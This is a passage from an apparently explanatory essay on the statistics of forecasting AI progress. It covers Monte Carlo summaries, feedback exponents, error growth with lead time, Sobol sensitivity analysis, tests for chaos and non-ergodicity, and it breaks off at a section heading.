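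The correlation between compute and software progress could be positive or negative. An investment boom pays for both chips and researchers, which makes the correlation positive. But researchers sometimes estimate software progress by subtracting compute's contribution from total progress. If they overestimate that contribution, they underestimate software progress, which makes the correlation negative and the total more certain than either part.

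Similarly, past growth rates constrain the ratio of λ to β in Jones's equation for research much better than they constrain either number. If a modeller draws the two separately, some runs will imply past growth rates that contradict the historical record, so it seems better to draw the ratio first.

### Growth rates that never change

A simple simulation draws one growth rate at the start of each run and keeps it throughout. If effective compute grows tenfold a year for three years and then threefold a year, the toy model takes 9.3 years to cover six orders of magnitude, instead of the 6.0 it would take at a constant tenfold rate. No run with a constant rate can represent that slowdown. Drawing a new rate independently each year makes the spread of outcomes too narrow, because fast and slow years cancel out. Over nine years, the spread of the average rate shrinks to a third of the spread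 for a single year.

In Kwa's model, the number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year, and compute growth slows at about the same time. This happens on the same schedule in every run, so his range of dates doesn't reflect uncertainty about when money or recruits will run short. A better simulation would also sample the year of the slowdown.

### Reading the result

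The number of runs is the smallest of a modeller's problems. For a result near 50%, the standard error with N runs is 50/√N percentage points. That is half a point for the 10,000 runs that Epoch AI summarises for Davidson's model, and about a tenth of a point for Tadepalli's 200,000.

The output is a distribution of dates. Runs that never reach the target must be counted at its late end, because leaving them out makes the forecast look earlier and more certain.

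A mean is a bad summary of such a set of runs. If nine runs take five years and one takes 200, the median is 5 and the mean is 24.5, which isn't close to any of the runs. The median alone doesn't show how widely the results are spread. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord discusses Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks almost anyone who heard "4 years" would take it to mean three to five.

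### When the range includes zero

The toy model with feedback reaches infinite software efficiency after 1/(ek) years, where e is the strength of the feedback and k is 1.10 a year. Halving e doubles that time. Every row in the table below starts from threefold yearly growth.

| e | Gain after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.8 | 7.3 | 38 | never |
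| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 81 | never |
| 0.05 | 3.1 | 10 | 140 | 18.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 12 | 330 | 9.1 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 18 | 38,000 | 4.6 |

After one year, today's measurements could hardly tell the rows apart. After four, they differ by a factor of a thousand.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that early on it is hard to tell whether the forces that speed research up are growing faster than those that slow it down. They add that uncertainty margins "rapidly explode" under exponential growth or hyperbolic growth (which reaches infinity at a finite date), so a mean or median may be of little use to someone making a decision.

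Errors grow quickly even without feedback, as their own arithmetic shows. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5x from better chips, 2.5x from investment and 3x from algorithms, and round the result down to 10x, which gives a ten-billion-fold gain over a decade. They also cite an estimate of 6x for algorithms. Using 6x instead of 3x doubles the yearly gain, which multiplies the ten-year total by 2^10, or about a thousand. They recommend using several models, combining their forecasts and revising them often. This should help with errors that differ between models, but less with a feedback exponent whose sign none of the modellers knows.

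Suppose a modeller estimates e at 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1. (Forethought's range for the returns to research is far wider, corresponding to e between −0.3 and 1.3 when β = 0.5.) If the uncertainty is normally distributed, e is zero or less in about 16% of the runs, and those runs never give a date. The 10th percentile is 4.0 years and the median is 9.1, but there is no finite 90th percentile, so the 80% range extends from 4.0 years to never. The upper end is finite only if the standard error is below 0.078. Even at 0.05, the range would be 5.5 to 25 years.

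The mean is still infinite after dropping the runs without a date. A wait of more than t years requires an e between 0 and 1/(kt), and the chance of drawing a value in that narrow range is roughly proportional to its width. A wait ten times as long is therefore about a tenth as likely. In this example, the runs that take 100 to 1,000 years add about six years to the average, those that take 1,000 to 10,000 years add another six, and so does each further tenfold range. A computer will still print an average, but its size depends on how close to zero the smallest positive e happened to fall.

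Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, derive the same infinite mean for a version of this model in which improvements arrive at random times. They also calculate the uncertainty that remains when e is known exactly. In their example, e is 0.39, each improvement doubles the software, and the first arrives after 4.5 months on average. The mean wait for the explosion is then 19 months, with a 90% range of about 10 to 32 months. As the explosion approaches, the range shrinks in months but not relative to the time left. Smaller, more frequent improvements would narrow the range. Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, not as forecasts of AI.

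### How error grows with lead time

Instead of guessing at ranges, a forecaster can look at how wrong a method has been in the past. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for simple trend extrapolation. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, changes each year by a steady amount μ plus a random shock n:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

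To forecast t years ahead, they take the latest y and add t times the average of the last m yearly growth rates. The forecast can miss for two reasons:

- **Shocks accumulate.** Each of the next t years brings an independent shock with variance K², so together they add tK² to the variance of the error.
- **The growth rate is off.** An average of m noisy rates differs from the true μ by an error with variance K²/m. The forecast repeats that error every year, so after t years the error is t times as large and its variance is t² times as large, or t²K²/m.

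The total is K²(t + t²/m). The forecaster has to estimate K from the same few growth rates, and when the estimate comes out too low, the forecast's errors look large by comparison. Measured in units of the estimated yearly noise variance, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

as long as m is greater than 3. For m = 5 this gives 2.4 at one year, 60 at ten years and 200 at twenty. The square roots are easier to picture: the typical error is about 1.5, 8 and 14 times a typical yearly fluctuation. (In a chaotic system, errors would at first grow exponentially instead.)

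The shocks and the misestimated growth rate contribute equally to the expected squared error when the lead time t equals m, and the growth rate's share increases with lead time. With m = 5, the misestimated growth rate accounts for two thirds of the expected squared error at ten years and four fifths at twenty. METR's record of task horizons goes back to 2019, so on this model the two contributions would be equal at about seven years. But a forecaster who trusts only the faster trend since 2024 has two or three yearly growth rates, which is too few for the formula to give a finite answer.

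Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on historical records, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They collected data on 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then made hindcasts, or forecasts made as if from a past date. For each possible starting year, they estimated the growth rate from the previous five changes and forecast every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what had happened.

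The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond explain the gap by autocorrelation, meaning that unusually fast progress in one year tends to continue into the next. When they let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next, the predicted errors fitted well across lead times from 1 to 20 years. But they had picked 63% to match the errors. Averaging over the individual technologies gave only 25%, a value their statistical tests rejected. So the evidence is stronger for how error grows with lead time than for why it is so large. Beyond 11 years there was also some sign of bias, with progress a little slower than forecast.

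They forecast medians rather than means because uncertainty about the growth rate makes the expected cost grow without limit as the lead time increases. The reason is much the same as in the feedback model.

Kwa's model and both toy models have no yearly shocks. Each run draws its inputs once and then follows a smooth curve, so the models omit the term proportional to t and their near-term ranges are too narrow. This matters less over long lead times because the t² term dominates.

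Applying the size of these errors directly to AI would be risky. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also improved less steadily. DNA sequencing improved fastest, at about 2.3-fold a year, and effective compute in AI is growing several times faster than that. AI may also start to speed up its own improvement, a possibility the researchers didn't have to consider for a product like beer.

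### Which input matters most

The simplest way to find out which input matters most is to vary one at a time. METR's Kwa plotted the median date for 99% automation of AI research against each of his parameters, while sampling the others as usual. Later dates came mainly from a high β or a slow conversion of capability into automation, and the median passed 2036 only when both were present. He also pointed out that a single parameter in the AI Futures Model, which sets whether each doubling of the task horizon is easier than the last, can move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Epoch AI has also published a parameter analysis of Davidson's model, though it calls the analysis "superficial".

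This method shows how far an input can move the answer. It doesn't show how much of the total uncertainty comes from that input, and it can miss effects that depend on two inputs together. Variance-based sensitivity analysis, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol developed, addresses both problems. For an output Y and an input x, the first-order Sobol index is

S = Var(E[Y | x]) / Var(Y)

To calculate it, a modeller holds x at some value, averages Y over all the other inputs, and repeats this for many values of x. The variance of these averages divided by the variance of Y is the share of Y's variance that a forecaster could expect to remove by learning x exactly. A second measure, the total index, also includes all of x's interactions with other inputs. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024), if an input's total index is small, a modeller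 can safely fix that input at any reasonable value.

In the steady-growth toy model, the calculation is simple because the logarithm of the wait is log G minus the logarithm of yearly growth, measured in orders of magnitude. If G ranges from 4 to 8 and the yearly factor from 3 to 10, with G and growth both drawn from log-uniform distributions, G accounts for 47% of the variance in the logarithm of the wait and growth for 53%. If the modeller narrows the yearly factor to between 4 and 6, growth's share falls to 12%, although the equation hasn't changed. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021), on nuclear physics, likewise warns that a parameter with a strong effect can have a small Sobol index if its range is narrow.

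At least one model of AI progress has had a variance-based analysis, and it is Tadepalli's. In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if two ratios both exceed 1. The efficiency returns compare the growth of AI's efficiency with the growth of research effort, and his best guess is 1.07. The capability returns, with a best guess of 3.45, measure whether AI takes over research tasks fast enough to stop human work from becoming the bottleneck. These are the six inputs, with the share of uncertainty about the outcome that learning each one would remove:

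| Input | Best guess | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, yearly factor | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 45% |
| Research staff, yearly factor | 2.4 | 1.9 to 3.2 | 11% |
| Rarity of long research tasks | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of task-horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
| Task horizon, yearly factor | 6.9 | 4.8 to 10.6 | 0% |

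With every input at its best guess, both ratios exceed 1 and progress explodes. Progress explodes in only 49% of the 200,000 draws, because both conditions have to hold in the same draw. In another 37% of draws, only the efficiency condition fails. Progress explodes in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Learning all five other inputs at once would remove 24% of the uncertainty, and learning efficiency alone would remove 45%. The remaining 31% or so comes from interactions between efficiency and the other inputs, so the total index for efficiency is about 76%. Tadepalli concludes that better measurements of efficiency in frontier systems would do most to settle the question. That seems right given his ranges, which are widest for efficiency because published estimates disagree most about it.

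The zero for task horizons needs more caution because the range for that input covers only the statistical error around METR's trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days. The trend since 2019, a doubling every 196 days or a factor of about 3.6 per year, lies outside that range. Using it would lower the best guess for the capability returns to about 2.3, which is still well above 1, so leaving it out probably matters little here.

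Sobol's method also assumes independent inputs, as *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods* (2024) points out. Tadepalli justifies drawing his inputs independently by saying that they come from unrelated data sources. But faster algorithmic progress could raise both efficiency and software's share of task-horizon growth, even if the two are measured from unrelated data. The two conditions would then hold together somewhat more often than in his runs. The 49% is the share of draws from distributions that he chose to span the published evidence, and he warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion.

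## Testing for chaos

The errors so far have come from uncertain inputs and yearly shocks. A chaotic model could not forecast far ahead even with exact inputs and no shocks, because tiny errors in its starting state would grow exponentially while its values stayed within bounds.

Suppose two runs of a model start a small distance d₀ apart. If the model is chaotic, the distance between them after t years is at first roughly

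d(t) = d₀ × e^(Lt)

L is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby paths separate. Strictly, it is the value that (1/t) × ln(d(t)/d₀) approaches over a long time when d₀ is infinitesimally small. A model with several variables has several exponents, but the largest soon determines how fast the paths separate. Motion that is bounded and never settles into a repeating pattern is chaotic if its largest exponent is positive.

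If a forecaster can tolerate an error of D, the forecast is useful until d(t) reaches D, which happens at

T = (1/L) × ln(D / d₀)

This is the predictability limit. Measuring the starting state ten times as accurately divides d₀ by ten and adds ln(10)/L, or 2.3/L, to T. Each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount. If errors doubled every year, for example, L would be 0.69, and a forecaster who could tolerate ten times the initial error could forecast 3.3 years ahead. Measurements ten times as accurate would extend that to 6.6 years, and measurements a hundred times as accurate would extend it to ten years.

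### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simple example. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. Suppose the ball arrives slightly to one side of where the forecaster expected it. It then meets the disk's surface at a slightly different angle, and the reflection doubles the difference in angle. By the time the ball has crossed the 5 cm to the next disk, the original error has grown by a factor of at least

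2 × 5 cm / 2 cm = 5

An error the size of an atom, 10^−10 m, therefore grows to 5^12 × 10^−10 m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre might miss completely. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball much more precisely than to within an atom's width, so nobody can predict more than about 12 bounces.

The Lyapunov exponent here is at least ln 5, or about 1.6, per bounce. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely adds fewer than nine bounces to that.

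Heninger wrote this for AI Impacts, a research group, as part of an argument about what a superintelligence could predict, not about forecasts of AI progress. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) claim that intelligence brings diminishing returns wherever success depends on predicting a chaotic system, and that on some tasks even an unlimited mind could perform only at a low level. They accept that there are undoubtedly many other tasks where AI could far surpass people. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) lists arguments that chaos might change, suggesting for instance that people may be harder to manipulate than some scenarios assume, but offers the list as "a springboard for discussion, not a list of conclusions".

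A pinball player can control the ball without predicting its path far ahead. A good player catches the ball on a flipper and aims it again, so errors never have twelve bounces to grow. Heninger observes that professionals score mostly in the parts of the board where the ball is predictable. The limit of 12 bounces applies to someone who can only watch, and it doesn't limit a player's score. A forecaster of AI progress can mostly only watch, so the formula is relevant, but only if AI progress is chaotic.

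### What Lorenz found in 1963 and 1969

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across chaos when he restarted a weather simulation from a printout. The computer held .506127 in memory but had printed .506, according to the American Physical Society. *Chaos at fifty*, in Physics Today, quotes Lorenz as saying that the differences between the two runs doubled about every four days until all resemblance disappeared in the second month. This fits the formula, since an error of 0.000127 takes about 13 doublings, or 52 days, to reach 1.

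Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, then found the same behaviour in three equations, a simplified description of fluid heated from below. The simulated fluid reversed its direction of circulation at irregular intervals. Lorenz found that each peak in one of the variables almost exactly determined the next. He plotted each peak against the one before it and got a curve that seemed steeper than 45 degrees everywhere. An error in one peak therefore became a larger error in the next, and after k peaks the error was the initial error times the product of the k slopes. In an idealised version of the curve, every slope is 2, so the error doubles from one peak to the next.

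Even so, a forecaster could in principle predict that model as far ahead as they liked by making the initial error small enough. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some systems can't be forecast beyond a certain time, however precise the measurements. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the reasoning with round numbers. Suppose a weather model can forecast seven days ahead, and each halving of the size of its grid boxes reveals smaller motions whose errors grow twice as fast. The first halving then adds only 3.5 days, the second adds 1.75, and infinitely many would bring the total to 14 days.

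That figure depends on the assumed halving of the error-doubling time, and nobody has proved that the exact equations of fluid flow have such a limit. *One Saddle Point and Two Types of Sensitivities* notes that the 1969 model is mathematically linear, so its sensitivity has a different source from the 1963 model's. The paper argues against treating either model as proof of a universal two-week limit.

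### Whether a model of AI progress can be chaotic

Both toy models have too few variables to be chaotic. Each has one, and a self-contained set of smooth equations needs at least three. With one variable, there is only one direction of change at any given level, so the variable can rise, fall or stay put, but it can never reverse. With two variables, paths are curves on a plane that can't cross, and a bounded path can do little more than settle down or go round a loop. With three, paths can pass over and under one another, which makes chaos possible.

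In Kwa's model for METR, the equations determine only software efficiency, while compute and the number of researchers follow preset curves. Two runs with the same curves can't cross, so a run that starts ahead stays ahead. Davidson's model and *GATE* carry more than three variables from one time step to the next, so counting variables can't establish whether they are chaotic.

The rule about three variables applies only to smooth equations. A model that jumps from one year to the next can be chaotic with a single variable. The standard example is the logistic map:

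x next year = r × x × (1 − x)

With r = 2, x settles at 0.5. With r = 3.2, it eventually alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80. With r = 4, it typically never repeats, and small errors double each year on average, so an error of one in a million makes the forecast useless after about 20 years.

The economist Richard Day brought this kind of mathematics to the theory of growth in *Irregular growth cycles* (1982) and *The Emergence of Chaos from Classical Economic Growth* (1983). The second paper showed that a deterministic growth process can produce erratic fluctuations. Day concluded that a marked change in an economy's behaviour need not mean that we have misunderstood how it works. The same could be true of a break in an AI trend, though most breaks surely have more ordinary explanations.

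A later example is Kiminori Matsuyama's growth model, which has both investment and innovation. Gardini, Sushko and Naimzada (2008) analyse it in *Growing through chaotic intervals*. The model's single variable, x, is the amount of capital relative to the number of products that firms have invented. Firms only accumulate capital when x is below 1, and also innovate when it is above 1. The outcome depends on a growth parameter, G, and on how strongly demand responds to prices. For one plausible strength of that response, the economy grows steadily if G is above 1.44, alternates between the two regimes at G = 1.1, and is chaotic at G = 1.05.

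The chaos at 1.05 is mild. Lorenz's product of slopes shows that a small error in a path starting at x = 1.05 roughly doubles over the first eight steps. Because x stays between 0.98 and 1.05, its error can't exceed about 7%, however long the forecast. Gardini and colleagues also find that the path visits four narrow intervals in a fixed order and moves within them as if pushed by small random shocks. A positive Lyapunov exponent therefore doesn't by itself make a forecast useless, because how far the chaotic variable can move also matters.

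Research feedback also works against chaos in most models of AI progress, because it makes their variables reinforce one another. If no variable ever slows the growth of another, a run that starts ahead in every variable stays ahead in all of them. Any run that starts between two others therefore stays between them, so a modeller can bound the effect of an uncertain starting state with two runs, one starting with every variable at its lowest plausible value and one with every variable at its highest.

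The mathematician Morris Hirsch proved a stronger result for such systems in the 1980s. If every variable also affects all the others, at least indirectly, almost every bounded path approaches a steady state. But the theorem doesn't apply when effective compute grows without limit. *GATE* has ceilings, but some of its quantities compete. For example, chips running AI systems can't train new ones at the same time. So the theorem makes chaos seem less likely in these models but doesn't rule it out.

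### A 10% error in the starting level

In the feedback toy model with e = 0.1, software becomes infinitely efficient after 9.1 years. If the starting software level S is really 1.1 and not 1, as the modeller estimated, the wait is multiplied by 1.1^−0.1. This shortens it by just under 1%, or about one month.

The two levels nevertheless move far apart. The ratio between them grows from 1.1 to 1.24 after five years and 2.3 after eight. After nine years, very close to the date, it is about a hundred million. Someone who looked only at levels would think a small initial error had ruined the forecast.

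The two runs follow the same path a month apart, and their levels aren't bounded, so this isn't chaos. Software that improves threefold a year improves by about 10% in its first month, so a run that starts 10% higher stays a month ahead. Reducing the initial error from 10% to 1% reduces the shift to about three days, whereas in a chaotic system a tenfold reduction would only postpone the point at which the forecast fails.

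Exponential growth can look chaotic on the wrong scale. With e = 0, the difference between the two levels grows exponentially at a rate of 1.10 a year, which a modeller might mistake for a positive Lyapunov exponent. On a logarithmic scale, the difference is constant.

A preset slowdown can make the forecast date shift further. If annual growth falls from threefold to 1.5-fold before the software reaches its target, making up a 10% deficit takes nearly three months instead of one. A large error in the starting state can also shift the date by many months without any chaos. This happens in Kokotajlo's pencil-and-paper model, where the shift doesn't grow with lead time. In the toy model, halving the feedback exponent delays the date by 9.1 years, about a hundred times as much as the 10% error in the starting level does.

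### How to run the test

Lorenz recommended comparing pairs of numerical solutions that start from nearly identical states. For a model of AI progress, the procedure could go like this:

1. Run the model once, then again with one state variable changed by one part in a million. Keep all the parameters the same. If the model has random shocks, use the same random numbers in both runs.
2. At every step, take the logarithm of each growing variable and calculate the distance between the two runs. Plot the logarithm of that distance against time.
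3. Look for a long, straight, rising stretch. Its slope is an estimate of L. The line will flatten once the runs are as far apart as any two unrelated runs, so leave that part out.
4. Check whether one run is just ahead of the other by a fixed time. In the feedback toy model even the logarithms separate near the final date, and this check shows why.
5. Repeat the test with changes to the other variables, from different starting points, and with many draws of the parameters.
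6. Run everything again with a much smaller time step.

The last step is necessary because a simulation can create chaos that isn't in the equations. Suppose adoption of some technology follows dx/dt = 3x(1 − x), with time in years. The exact solution rises smoothly to 1 and stays there. A simulation with a time step of one year instead calculates x + 3x(1 − x), which is the fully chaotic logistic map with r = 4 after rescaling x. With monthly steps, the curve is smooth again. If the chaos disappears as the step shrinks, the numerical method produced it. But if the yearly step is a real feature of the model, for example because budgets are set annually, shrinking it would change the model.

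Testing many parameter draws matters because chaos may exist only in a narrow range of parameter values. In the growth model that Gardini and colleagues studied, chaos appears abruptly as G passes 1 and disappears by G = 1.1. A modeller who tested only the median inputs could easily miss it. The starting state matters too. Palmer notes that the same equations can be predictable from one state and unpredictable from another, which is why weather forecasters typically run about 50 simulations from slightly different states.

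Thresholds can also make tests for chaos misleading. If a model like Davidson's made the investors' "wake-up" depend on AI reaching a certain level, two nearly identical runs might cross that level in different time steps and suddenly move apart. A single such jump isn't chaos, but chaos becomes a concern if the model keeps returning to the threshold, as Matsuyama's does.

### Where chaos could enter

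Chaos seems most likely to arise in investment. If companies order capacity because chips are scarce today, the new factories all open about two years later, prices fall, and companies order little until the next shortage. The delay also means that a model with fewer than three variables can be chaotic, because its behavior depends on every order from the last two years, and each of those past values acts as another variable.

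*Profits, Cycles, and Chaos* modifies Richard Goodwin's older model of growth cycles so that technical change depends on economic conditions. The modified model settles into a regular cycle, but under certain conditions, adding a periodic influence, such as seasonal changes in the workforce, makes the cycle irregular. Most models of AI progress can't produce this kind of behavior because they fix the growth of compute in advance. In the basic version of *GATE*, the planner would foresee a glut and avoid it.

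Chaos could also come from competition. An agent-based model simulates each company separately, with its own budget and rules for when to copy a rival, raise money or give up. One company's gain is often another's loss, so the variables no longer all reinforce one another, and the shortcut of using two extreme runs fails. A modeller would need to run the full test, and the result could depend on which output they looked at, because a small change might decide which company leads but hardly affect when some company reaches a given level of AI capability.

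Individual events might matter in the same way. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) treats whether a single person can have a lasting effect on history as a question of sensitivity to starting conditions, and notes that historians disagree about the answer. If one researcher's decision to change jobs can determine who builds what, a model that treats research as a smooth flow of effort can't capture that effect.

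So a model's equations can test negative for chaos even if the world is chaotic. Palmer describes a weather forecasting experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig took two nearly identical atmospheric states and made the difference between them a thousand times smaller. The tiny differences grew rapidly in physics-based models but not in an AI model trained on past weather, even though such AI models forecast about as well. A forecaster who tested only the AI model might conclude that much better measurements would allow much longer forecasts. Models of AI progress average over companies and people, so they could be wrong in the same way.

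Looking for chaos directly in the data is harder. Lorenz suggested waiting for the atmosphere to return almost exactly to an earlier state and then seeing whether the same weather followed. AI progress never returns to an earlier state, because capabilities keep rising. A researcher could look for repeats in the yearly growth rates instead, but METR's record of task horizons goes back only to 2019. Financial markets have far longer records, but even there AI Impacts is sceptical of the published evidence, because chaos is hard to tell from noise.

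In the hindcasts by Farmer and Lafond, errors grew with lead time roughly as expected from random shocks and a misjudged trend. This doesn't show whether progress is chaotic either, because chaos that plays out within a year or so would look just like random yearly shocks in their data. Forecasters could treat such chaos as random shocks, and would need a different kind of forecast only if the chaos were slower.

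### Weather and climate

Even when chaos makes a system's path unpredictable, its statistics may be predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, estimated that errors in weather forecasts double every two to four days, which seemed to limit day-to-day forecasts to a few weeks. He thought averages over a year or a decade might be predictable much further ahead, because the ocean and other parts of the climate system change slowly.

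Some parts of AI progress also change slowly. Most of the factories and power stations that will supply chips and electricity two years from now are already under construction, so total compute may be fairly predictable that far ahead, even if nobody can say which company will use it best.

Lorenz also separated forecasts of what the climate will do from estimates of how it would differ if, say, carbon dioxide doubled. The second kind doesn't require knowing the order in which events will happen. For AI, a modeller might ask how much later automated coding would arrive if compute grew half as fast. A simulation could estimate that delay reasonably well even if its predicted arrival date were unreliable, as long as its equations were roughly right.

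But Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Forecasting when AI will first reach some level also means predicting a single event on one path rather than an average, so the effect of chaos on the date depends on how large and how long the swings are. If effective compute is growing threefold a year, a 7% swing like the one in Matsuyama's model would move the date by about three weeks. A boom and bust in chip investment could slow growth for several years and move the date by years.

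## Allowing for path dependence and changing conditions

Monte Carlo runs simulate thousands of possible histories, but AI will develop only once, so an average over the runs can mislead even when every equation is right. The equations can also become wrong as companies, governments and research methods change.

### What non-ergodic means

A quantity is ergodic if its average over one long history approaches its expected value, which is its average over all possible histories:

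(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T → E[x] as T grows

In *Reproducibility and weak ergodicity breaking*, the physicist Ole Peters explains ergodicity with a coin that scores +1 for heads and −1 for tails. If someone keeps tossing it, the average score approaches zero, which is also the expected value, so the score is ergodic. If they toss it once and write down the same score forever, the average stays at +1 or −1. If they keep a running total of many tosses, the total is a random walk, and its average over time never settles. That average changes more and more slowly, though, so it can easily look settled.

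Economists have used the word "ergodicity" so loosely that *Samuelson and Davidson on ergodicity* compares it to a shibboleth, which insiders repeat and outsiders find empty. Forecasters need to separate three problems that are often grouped under the term. The average over many histories may differ from what happens in a typical one. Early events may lock in an outcome, as when a single coin toss decides all later results. Or the rules may change, as when someone swaps the coin. This third problem is separate from ergodicity. In *On an Example of Vienneau's*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) points out that a process can be ergodic even if its statistics change over time, and non-ergodic even if they stay the same. Chaotic processes are often ergodic.

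### Peters's gamble

Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, describes a gamble in which a player's wealth rises by 50% on heads and falls by 40% on tails. The expected change is a gain of 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. For players who start with $100:

| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth |
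|---|---|---|
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 50 | $1,147 | $7.18 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, about 14% of players have more than they started with, and only 1% have at least the average amount. More than half of that average comes from players who tossed at least 71 heads, about one player in 60,000. A simulation of 10,000 players would probably include none of them, so it would usually underestimate the average by a wide margin.

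Changes in the logarithm of wealth are ergodic here, although wealth itself isn't. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) show in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* that as the game gets longer, the average change in the logarithm approaches its expected value, a loss of about 5% a round. They add that fluctuations reduce typical growth even when they leave expected growth unchanged.

### What to report from Monte Carlo runs

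Effective compute also grows by multiplication. Suppose each run draws a yearly growth rate with a standard deviation of 0.21 orders of magnitude and keeps it for ten years. At the end, the mean of effective compute is about 120,000 times the median, and fewer than 1% of the runs reach the mean. A forecaster should therefore report the median and a few other quantiles, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles. Quantiles also convert directly between linear and logarithmic scales. The median of the logarithms is the logarithm of the median, which isn't true of the mean.

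The same mistake can occur in a model's inputs. If effective compute is equally likely to grow threefold or tenfold each year, the average growth factor is 6.5, but typical growth over many years is √(3 × 10), or about 5.5-fold a year. Growing by six orders of magnitude takes 8.1 years at the typical rate and 7.4 years at the average rate.

Economists commonly use expected utility to analyse decisions, weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Peters objects that this averages over parallel worlds that nobody can visit, and he recommends maximising growth over time instead. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility makes no assumption about ergodicity, because it ranks options and does not require anyone to receive the average.

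They give an example with $10,000 and three rounds. Option A divides the money by 1,000 every round, leaving less than a cent. Option B multiplies it by ten every round, except for a one-in-10,000 chance each time of losing practically everything. That possible loss is so extreme that B has the lower average growth rate. Yet almost everyone would choose B and end up with $10 million. Over 10,000 rounds, B would ruin 63% of players, and the growth rate would be a good warning. AI forecasts that reach a few years ahead are much closer to the three-round case. A government deciding how to prepare for very fast progress needs to know about the fast runs, even though the typical run is slower.

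### Early events that settle the outcome

In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur published a model of two technologies, A and B, that compete for users. The users arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also benefits more from a technology that more people already use. At first, each user takes their favourite, so A's lead over B follows a random walk. Once either technology is far enough ahead, its popularity outweighs the preference of users who favour the other, and everyone who arrives later chooses it.

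Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for users, and one takes over once it leads by ten users. If they start level, each has a 50% chance of winning, and it takes an average of 100 users for one to take over. If A happens to get three users ahead early on, its chance rises to 65%. One technology always takes over eventually, and it may be the one that would have served people worse in the long run.

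Arthur and his colleagues also studied lock-in with urns. The simplest, the Pólya urn, starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. After many draws, the share of red balls settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. The average over many urns is 50%, but this doesn't help predict where a particular urn will settle. Once an urn has six red balls out of ten, the final share of red has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which falls to 5 points if the urn has 60 red balls out of 100. The early draws matter most, so a forecaster who waits until after them can predict the final share much more accurately. In Arthur's other urns, the leading colour's chance of being drawn rises faster than its share, so one colour can take over almost completely.

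AI hardware partly fits this model. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games, but the chips turned out to suit neural networks too. Researchers then wrote more software for the chips, which made the chips more attractive to later researchers. The transformer, the architecture of most current language models, also suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea can succeed because it suits the available machines, even if another idea was better.

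But the users in Arthur's model are small and arrive one by one, while a few AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year and can pay to switch. Google designs its own AI chips, and researchers can test a new architecture on a small scale before anyone commits to it. So lock-in seems more likely to delay a better technology than to exclude it forever. Lock-in would also change a forecast of overall progress only if the competing technologies would have improved at quite different rates.

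A modeller can represent lock-in fairly easily if it happened before the simulation starts. Shalizi explains that any non-ergodic process with unchanging statistics is a mixture of ergodic ones. Chance picks one at the beginning, and the history follows it forever. A Monte Carlo simulation that draws its parameters once per run has the same structure. Choosing parameters for the alternatives is difficult because data from one history provide little information about the others. This matters if researchers might still switch paradigms. In 2021 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Biological Anchors partly because he expected people to find a new paradigm before the current one succeeded. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that no such shift had occurred by 2026.

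### Whether non-ergodicity defeats probability forecasts

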